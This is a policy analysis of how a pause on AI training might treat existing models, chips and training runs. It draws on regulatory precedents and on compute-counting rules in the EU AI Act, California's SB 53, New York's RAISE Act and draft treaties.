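In 1969, Canada limited the number of salmon boats on its Pacific coast. Owners retired small boats and used the licences for larger ones, so officials began to restrict tonnage as well. Owners then spent more on engines, electronics and nets. Economists call this capital stuffing. The superpowers did something similar when they added warheads to a frozen number of missile launchers.

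If the owners of 100 boats replace their 200-horsepower engines with 300-horsepower ones, the fleet's power rises from 20,000 to 30,000 horsepower, but the government still counts 100 boats. Capping horsepower would stop this, but owners could still buy better sonar or fish more days, and every new limit makes whatever remains unrestricted more valuable.

Owners of frozen chips would have at least as much reason as fishermen to improve whatever the freeze did not cover. When all fishing boats get faster, much of the money spent on them is wasted because they compete for the same fish, whereas AI companies that all get more out of their chips can each end up with a better model.

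### Inflated baselines

Owners can also inflate the baseline. The best-documented case comes from carbon markets. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to buyers in richer countries. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so a factory could profit by producing more of it.

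The rules were meant to prevent this by limiting credits according to each factory's past production. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*, studied monitoring reports and found that some factories produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for it than when they could not. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that waste gas at Russian factories under a similar scheme rose to unprecedented levels once the factories could earn credits for the extra amount.

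These factories were paid for each tonne, so they had a stronger motive than a company that wants a larger allowance. But if a pause measured baselines over a future period, as the Montreal Protocol did for developing countries, an AI company could run low-value training jobs to raise its own.

### Acting before a restriction applies

Builders in the West Bank rushed to start homes before the 2009 moratorium, but it is hard to know what they would have built without it. The effect of threatened regulation is easier to measure in American forests because the threat varied between pieces of land.

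The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees. If it settles on private land, the Endangered Species Act can stop the owner from cutting timber. An owner can avoid this by cutting the trees before they are old enough to attract the birds. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners whose plots were closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger.

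This is stronger evidence than a single spike before a deadline, because timber prices and other general conditions affected owners both near the birds and far from them. Land near woodpeckers may still differ in ways the study could not measure. The owners were removing whatever would have brought the restriction onto their land, rather than trying to qualify for an exemption. Kaplow makes the same point in theory, arguing that when a government wants to preserve something, its owner may gain by destroying it first.

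A pause could give AI companies two reasons to act early. A company might start a large training run before the pause so that the run counted as existing. It might also publicly release a model's parameters, which can't be undone, before a rule on unreleased models took effect.

### Whether exemptions bought consent

The usual reply to these criticisms is that the law would not have passed without the exemption. Richard Revesz, a law professor who has written a book on the exempt coal plants, calls the exemption the Clean Air Act's fatal flaw. But he also told a 2016 meeting that it was "in some ways a way to buy the support of existing sources", according to Harvey (2016). The Cato Institute, an American think tank, adds that an exemption phases in a law's cost, which limits opposition.

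Some direct evidence for this comes from California. Stavins notes that in the 1960s, car owners there successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars they already owned. Future buyers of new cars were harder to organise, so regulators concentrated on new cars. This comes close to testing a law without an exemption, though it covers only one state and one industry.

The power plant exemption shows how hard such a bargain can be to end. In October 1998, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, Senator Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have given existing plants ten years to meet New Source Review. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced another bill to end the exemption, but Congress passed neither. By then the plants were nearly 30 years old or older, so their owners could hardly claim to need more time to recover their original investment. In the 2000s, according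 to Potts, more than 60 per cent of power plants were still wholly exempt from many of the act's requirements.

But Stavins points out that existing companies can also profit from strict standards for newcomers. A company might therefore have supported the law even with a less generous exemption, so its support does not show that Congress granted the smallest exemption needed to win it.

Kaplow also objects that relief can buy off opposition to a bad law as easily as to a good one, and that companies have more reason to lobby for privileges if they know they will be compensated whenever one ends. He notes that there is little evidence. A 1979 study found that federal highway money tended to go to states that required less compensation for people in the road's path. That suggests that paying losers can discourage a project rather than help it go ahead, although highways may not be a good guide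 to pollution law.

In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let companies trade emission allowances. An old plant that kept polluting used up allowances its owner could otherwise sell, so owners had a reason to clean it up or close it. Congress gave most of the allowances to existing plants for free, which still rewarded them for past activity, but the reward no longer depended on keeping an old boiler running. A cap on training compute with free allowances for existing AI companies could work similarly if governments could measure the compute.

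### Assets that wear out sooner

Stavins expects exemptions to do the most damage when assets last a long time, because owners can then put off replacing them for decades. Coal plants are therefore a poor guide to chips, which companies replace far more often. An exemption for the installed chips alone would shrink fairly quickly, but one attached to the data centre or its power connection could last as long as a coal plant's, even if the owner replaced the chips inside several times.

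He also expects more damage when new equipment is much better than old, since delaying it then means losing a larger improvement. Under the Clean Air Act, power plant owners did harm by keeping old boilers instead of installing cleaner ones. Under an AI pause, keeping old chips would help to slow training, which is the purpose of the freeze. Because chips improve quickly, AI companies would weaken the freeze by replacing theirs.

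A pause of one or two years could end before the retirement of exempt equipment made much difference. In Gruenspecht's estimates, the new-car standards took about six years to reduce all three pollutants. Rushing, inflated baselines and bigger engines would have effects sooner, and those effects don't depend on how long the equipment lasts.

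## How training compute and chip capacity are counted

Canada's salmon fleet became more powerful because the government limited the number of boats but not the size of their engines. Drafters of a pause on AI would also have to choose what to count. They could freeze the number of operations in a training run (FLOP), the speed of the installed chips (FLOP/s or H100-equivalents), or the electrical power the chips use (megawatts).

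The United States briefly had rules based on both operations and speed under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. That is the combined peak speed of about 101,000 H100s.

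### Converting between operations, speed and power

The number of operations in a training run is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the running time and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation is usually 20 to 60 per cent for language models, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish. Converting power into computing speed also requires knowing how much electricity each chip uses, which varies with the chip and the building.

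At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, as in the New York example, the chips in a 50 MW data centre have a combined peak speed of 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. In 90 days they perform about 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, about 5 × 10²⁵ at 20 per cent, and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 60 per cent.

| What the pause freezes | What can still grow |
|---|---|
| Operations in each training run | Number of runs, computation spent on answering users, quality of algorithms |
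| Total speed of installed chips | Length of runs, share of chips used for training, quality of algorithms |
| Electrical power | All of the items in the row above, plus operations per watt |

### Two ways to estimate a training run

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At 8 bits and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which adds up to 10²² operations (FLOP) in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Scher and colleagues give this example in their draft treaty and call its assumptions realistic but optimistic.

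The other method uses the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each training token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is slightly below the 10²³ FLOP at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and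 the formula counts only those.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 per cent more. At 16-bit precision, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would need 45 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 60 per cent utilisation, 68 days at 40 per cent and 136 days at 20 per cent. Over that range, an outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates but not the utilisation could misestimate the compute by a factor of up to three.

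Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission accepts any method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer's two estimates are 0.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.12 × 10²⁴, whether the run is legal depends on which estimate is used. The difference would hardly matter if exceeding the threshold only required the developer to file a report.

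### Which computation counts as training

Neither formula specifies which computation to include. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators look at the cumulative compute that went into a model, and the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

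| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data with another model | Counts, including discarded data | Doesn't count if other developers could reuse the data |
| Training the "teacher" model in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count |
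| Merging models with a shared origin | Counts the training of the merged models | Counts the shared part once and adds the rest |
| Building one model from several existing ones | Counts the training of all of them | Counts only the largest |

The difference in the last row can change the total by a factor of ten. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10²⁵ under the rule from Erben and colleagues. They admit that a developer could hide computation under their rule by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, though they have seen no sign of this.

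#### Number format

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. This seems right for training, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 32 bits and at 16 bits, according to Erben and colleagues. If regulators counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, developers could double their operations under the same limit by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

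Some newer methods replace most multiplications with additions, which use much less energy. Based on this difference, Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. If regulators adopted that figure, a developer could do about 38 times as much training for the same compute count.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, another program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer discards three of every four answers, each token used in training requires about 14 operations per parameter, including those used to generate the discarded answers, but the standard formula would count only six.

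Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both. The rule on private training data in the European Commission's guidelines appears to cover generated answers too, but the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the reward model that scores them.

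#### Distillation and failed experiments

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. Leaving out the teacher's training compute makes sense when the aim is to record how much computation went into the new model. Under a pause, however, developers could use an exempt frontier model as the teacher for new models that each stay below the limit. The new models would gain some of what the teacher had learned, but the compute used to train it would not count toward the limit.

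The European Commission also excludes safety testing and any computation that improves a model only through what its developers learn, such as exploratory research and experiments whose results they discard. If a pause copied this list, a company could use any amount of computing to look for better training methods, as long as no single experiment exceeded the limit on training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run more broadly, to include large searches for the best training settings.

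#### Adding successive runs together

Developers often train a model further after releasing it. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP counts all training since the start of pretraining, it would forbid any further training of today's frontier models, which have already exceeded it. If it counts only training after the cut-off date, developers could use up to another 10²⁴ FLOP on each existing model.

Scher and colleagues restart the compute count for post-training and set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Their definition of a run leaves open whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. If inspectors counted each run separately, a developer could put 9 × 10²³ FLOP into one model through ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. A limit on the total compute used on each model since the cut-off would prevent this, if inspectors could trace which model each run started from.

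### The covered chip cluster

The draft treaty also sets a limit on speed. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as a group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either total speed or total memory. The treaty would allow such clusters only in monitored facilities. The limits work out at 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same group if they meet any of these conditions:

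- They are in the same place.
- The combined bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections.
- They work together on the same task.

The treaty would cover three standard servers with eight H100s each in the same building, but not two, because their 16 chips are exactly at the limit.

The memory test is meant to stop developers from splitting illegal training across many small clusters. Twelve chips, each with half the speed and twice the memory of an H100, would count as six H100s by speed but 24 by memory, so the treaty would cover them.

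To compare chips that use different number formats, Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the score stays the same.

The treaty's threshold is 16 chips because of how long a cluster that size takes to reach the treaty's compute limits. It can reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, in about a week, but needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. Few individuals own 16 of these chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's technical body could later lower the threshold, perhaps to eight.

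### Why a fixed count does not fix capability

One objection is that the 16-chip threshold is far too strict. By the end of 2025 the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s working at 16 bits and 50 per cent utilisation would take about 2,000 years to complete a run of that size, or about 1,000 years at 8 bits. They also have too little memory for such a run. On this view, 64 chips would be safe, because even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, matching a frontier run would still take about 50 years.

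But a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency could come quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold gain each year, the low end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60. Even at that rate, a tenfold gain would take just over two years. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team that wrote the draft treaty, says that the recent trend appears to be much faster. The table shows how much compute today's algorithms would need to match the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP run that uses later algorithms.

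| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| Factor of 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.7 years |
| Factor of 60 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

At 8-bit precision, 64 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so a few years of algorithmic progress at past rates would make a cluster of that size much more dangerous. But those rates come from a period when thousands of researchers were free to improve algorithms. The treaty would restrict that research, so this concern is strongest if the restrictions fail. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

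The rates are uncertain. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring algorithmic progress at the frontier would require training very large models for comparison, which is too expensive to do often.

#### Faster chips

In its worked examples, the European Commission rates the A100, an earlier Nvidia chip, at 300 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the H100's speed. A company that replaced 10,000 A100s with 10,000 H100s would raise its capacity from about 3,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000.

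The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. Chip speed, the number of chips and the length of training runs contributed roughly equally, each growing by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 a year. A freeze on the number of chips would have stopped only one of these three sources of growth. A freeze on the chips' total speed would have stopped two, leaving only longer runs, which Erben and colleagues expect to stay under a year. More recently, most of the growth has come from adding chips.

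#### More computation after pretraining

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, as OpenAI did with o1. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP if it works through a problem at length and generates 100,000. This extra computation doesn't change the model's parameters, so a limit on training would not cover it. A limit on total chip speed would at least make developers choose between longer answers, more users and more training.

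A small amount of post-training can also improve a model substantially. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. They caution that small models trained this way lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's training compute for post-training, a share that Erben and colleagues admit they would not have foreseen a year earlier.

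#### The critics' case

Some critics reject compute as a guide altogether. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, argues that a model's capabilities depend on more than compute, and that its risks depend on more than its capabilities. MIRI accepts much of this criticism. It cites the researcher Sara Hooker, whose 2024 paper criticised compute thresholds, on the uncertain effects of post-training and inference and the difficulty of counting operations consistently.

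MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training a model, when it may be too late. They can estimate training compute in FLOP before a run begins. That is a good reason to define a ban on new training by compute, but it doesn't help much with choosing the limit. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence and calls its own limit a gamble.

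The right number also depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want to raise the EU's threshold for the most capable models from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Drafters who want to hold capability steady would have to lower their limit by a factor of at least three a year, on the estimates above, as algorithms improved. Most of the 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. A pause could do this by limiting both the size of training runs and the total speed of chips, since each limit covers some of the growth that the other allows.

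### Checking declared figures

Inspectors can start by comparing the two estimates of a training run's compute. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer could also falsify both figures so that they match, so inspectors need evidence from other sources.

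Electricity records are one independent check on how much computation a developer declares. On the assumptions above, 16,384 H100s running for 68 days would use about 40 gigawatt-hours. If the developer declared a tenth of the computation, it would have to explain where the rest of the electricity went. It could say that the chips were serving customers, which an electricity meter alone could not disprove. Cloud companies know more, including how many chips their customers rent and for how long, but regulators may lack the legal power to demand that information. Around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes the information harder for the EU to obtain.

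For chip speed, Scher and colleagues would have each country keep a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. Inspectors could compare the register with sales records and visit the sites. The register would also provide the baseline that the Sanders bill lacks.

These checks work best on large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 15 MW on the same assumptions. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. A cluster of 16 would draw about 24 kW, roughly as much as three home car chargers. MIRI concedes that monitoring probably isn't reliable at that size.

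## Existing models under the AI laws in force

Even with an accurate count of operations, inspectors would have to decide which model the operations belong to, and whether a model is still the old one after further training. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, already have rules on this. These laws require developers to publish documents, manage risks and report incidents, but they don't pause training, so a mistake about a model's age or identity usually means that a developer files a report late or not at all.

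### Older models and systems in the EU

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 111 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives companies that had put a model on the EU market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, moved many of the Act's dates but kept this one. In December 2026 the Commission can fine the provider of a newer model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while providers of older models still have eight months to comply.

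Whether a model counts as new depends on when its provider first supplied it in the EU, for example as a download, in a chatbot or through an API (an online connection for other companies' software). A model that was finished but unreleased on 2 August 2025 counts as new. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make an exception for a model that a company uses internally for work that is essential to a service it sells, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Such a model counts as already on the market.

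Article 111 also covers AI systems, meaning products built with AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which either have a use listed as sensitive, such as remote biometric identification, or are safety components of regulated products. The table gives the dates as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus.

| What is exempt | On the EU market before | Until when |
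|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
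| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

For high-risk systems, the cut-off is the day the rules start to apply. When the EU postponed the rules, it also moved the cut-off and made the exempt group larger. The rules for listed uses were originally due in August 2026. A company that first sells a face-recognition system in November 2027 will now be exempt, though it would have had to comply under the original date.

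The Omnibus's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, attach the exemption to the "type and model" of a system. If a company lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same design without new certification. This is a natural growth clause with no limit on quantity. A company could sell a single unit on 1 December 2027 and 10,000 more afterwards. The recitals are less clear about whether small changes end the exemption. In one sentence it lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", and in another only a significant change ends it.

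The Act's outright bans apply even to older high-risk systems. Article 111 makes the exemption subject to Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, these have included supplying systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. Anyone already selling such a system has to stop. The Act's exemptions are from its paperwork and safety requirements, which limits their value as a precedent for exempting existing models from a pause on training, since a pause is also a prohibition.

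### Models in training, and retraining older ones

The Act has no exemption for unfinished models. If developers had finished, were training or were planning a model on 2 August 2025 and expected difficulty complying, the Commission's guidelines ask them to tell the EU's AI Office how and when they would comply. Developers had two weeks to notify the Commission if a model was likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, which gave developers some relief. It also promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model of that size, which helps newcomers, whereas most exemptions in earlier sections favoured incumbents.

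Providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, in any of these cases:

- They can't do so for things they did in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is no longer available.
- Retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.

They have to disclose and justify each such gap. This resembles Shavell's argument about the old factory and its smoke scrubber, because retraining a model to fix its records could cost far more than keeping proper records from the start.

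For future runs, the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits. If it is below, they must keep tracking compute in case later training raises the total above that threshold. Regulators enforcing a pause could use these notifications as a first list of large runs under way, though the list would miss models that nobody planned to offer in the EU.

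### When a changed model becomes a new one

In the EU, whether a changed model counts as new depends on who changes it. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main pretraining run and to include anything its provider does to it afterwards. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), interprets this to mean that further training by the provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. The 2027 deadline for older models also covers their entire lifecycle. On this reading, a company could keep training a model it released in July 2025 and still have until the 2027 deadline to comply.

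Anyone else who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company that fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP becomes a provider and must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the modified model.

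The Commission chose a fraction because the same extra data takes more compute to learn in a larger model. A fixed number would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. But a modifier can only apply the fraction if they know the original compute or can estimate it. Otherwise, their limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Suppose the original model has systemic risk and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about the size of the largest runs by the end of 2025. A modifier who knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider, while the limit for one who can't even estimate it is fifty times lower.

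It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many customers fine-tune a model through its provider's API, so the provider keeps the parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the one-third rule doesn't apply.

#### Several small modifications

The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications. Suppose someone modifies a model of 10²⁵ FLOP four times, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. The extra training comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, more than the original. The result depends on how the rule is read:

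| How the modifications are counted | Line for each modification | Does anyone become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone, against the original model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ every time | No |
| Each one alone, against the model it started from | 3.3, 4.3, 5.3, then 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All of them together, against the original model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the total | Yes, at the second modification |

The second reading has some support in the guidelines, which count the compute used to train any parameters a developer starts from towards the new model's total. It is also the most permissive reading, because every modification raises the threshold for the next one. Eight companies could modify a model in turn, each adding slightly less than a third of its total compute so far, and raise that total from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁶ FLOP without any of them becoming a provider.

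A rule that adds modifications together has to specify whether to count them by company or by model. Counted by company, none of the four companies in the example would ever exceed the threshold. Counted by model, the second company would become a provider even though it did no more training than the first.

The Commission could probably stop an obvious evasion. The one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and officials could treat a planned series of small changes as one large change. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The question may not have mattered much so far, since the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met the one-third test.

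### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models (broadly, what the EU calls general-purpose models) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it four times, using 6 × 10²⁴ each time, the fourth round brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶ and makes it a frontier model. The developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into small rounds.

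New York adopted a definition that Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls nearly verbatim from California's. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Like California's, the new definition sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

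The first version of the RAISE Act also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendments removed both provisions. The distillation provision would have been useful in a pause, since a compute limit alone could miss distilled models.

Neither state's definition of a frontier model includes a date, so both cover models that passed 10²⁶ operations years ago. Age still matters for one of SB 53's duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others. SB 53 requires the same for a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, but sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A model already on sale when the law took effect therefore seems to need no report until its developer substantially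 modifies it. Other duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, don't depend on a release.

The laws also differ in how easily officials can change their thresholds. The Commission can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold itself, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53. They replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with annual recommendations to the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A pause would need something closer to the EU's arrangement, because better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit every year.

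### Whether a pause could use these definitions

The one-third rule is a poor test for a pause. The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could build on existing models without extra duties. If the rule misses an important modification, some documentation is missing, but the original provider is still responsible for its own model. The same mistake under a pause would allow a more capable model, which the pause is meant to prevent.

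A third of the compute for one of the largest runs is also a lot of training. The 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example is about 40 times what DeepSeek used to train R1, and about 1,700 times the limit on further training in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Much smaller changes can matter. For example, brief extra training improved one small model's mathematics score. Because the allowance is a fraction of the original training compute, it would be largest for the strongest models.

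The AI Act treats a provider's own changes to a model as part of the same model. This makes sense there because the provider has to keep its documents up to date and, for the largest models, keep reassessing the risks. In a pause that exempted existing models, the same rule would let the companies with the most chips keep training their existing models without limit. If "existing" also included models whose pretraining had begun, a company could start a run the day before the cut-off, finish it, and spend the whole pause improving the model.

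Release dates would make a practical cut-off because releases are usually public and easy to date. But this cut-off would give companies a reason to release unfinished or poorly tested models before the pause, as Israeli builders hurried to pour foundations. A register of finished models, with a digital fingerprint of each one's parameters, would avoid this if developers submitted their entries before they knew the cut-off.

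The EU's test for high-risk systems, a significant change in design, would probably lead to the kind of disputes that American officials and power companies had over "routine maintenance". A court can settle a dispute about a boiler years later, but a pause of one or two years might be over by then. A test based on capabilities would still be useful as a supplement to a compute limit, because it could catch a model that had improved a lot through distillation or a small amount of very effective training.

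The American count is the best starting point because it adds up every round of training. But it was written to decide which models are covered, so further training makes no difference once a model exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, and it remains one if its developer doubles the training. For a pause, the count would have to restart from zero at the cut-off and have its own, much lower limit. It would also have to carry over when another company trains the model further. New York's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company that only fine-tunes another's model may not be covered.

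Drafters who wanted to permit inference could adopt the EU's rule on further units of the same design. A company could then run as many copies of an exempt model as its chips allowed, provided it didn't change the parameters. That would be reasonable for a model that answers customers' questions, but the number of copies would need a limit for models able to automate AI research, which Barnett would treat differently.

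## What draft AI pause agreements do with existing models, runs and chips

The AI laws now in force let developers train models of any size, provided they file the right documents. Several drafts would make developers stop, and they treat existing work in different ways. To compare them, suppose that on the day a pause begins, a developer has:

- a finished model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP
- a training run planned at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 60 per cent complete
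- a half-built data centre
- 50,000 chips on order

The unfinished run has already used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the total for the finished model, and needs another 2 × 10²⁶.

### GPT-4 as the baseline

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They asked all AI laboratories to pause "the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories asked for a pause only in training, so developers could keep using every finished model and keep training models no more powerful than GPT-4.

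PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed counting a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety.

This baseline was out of date when PauseAI published it in October 2024. In July, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times as much compute. By the end of 2025, the largest runs had used 50 times as much. The proposal has no clause for existing models above the line. An international agency would approve deployments, but it is unclear whether a model already on sale would need approval.

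The three tests also began to give different results over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, which is at the low end of estimates, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in March 2023 would take about 2 × 10²³ in December 2026. A developer could therefore surpass GPT-4 while staying far below the compute limit, and only the capability test, which is the hardest to apply in advance, would prevent this.

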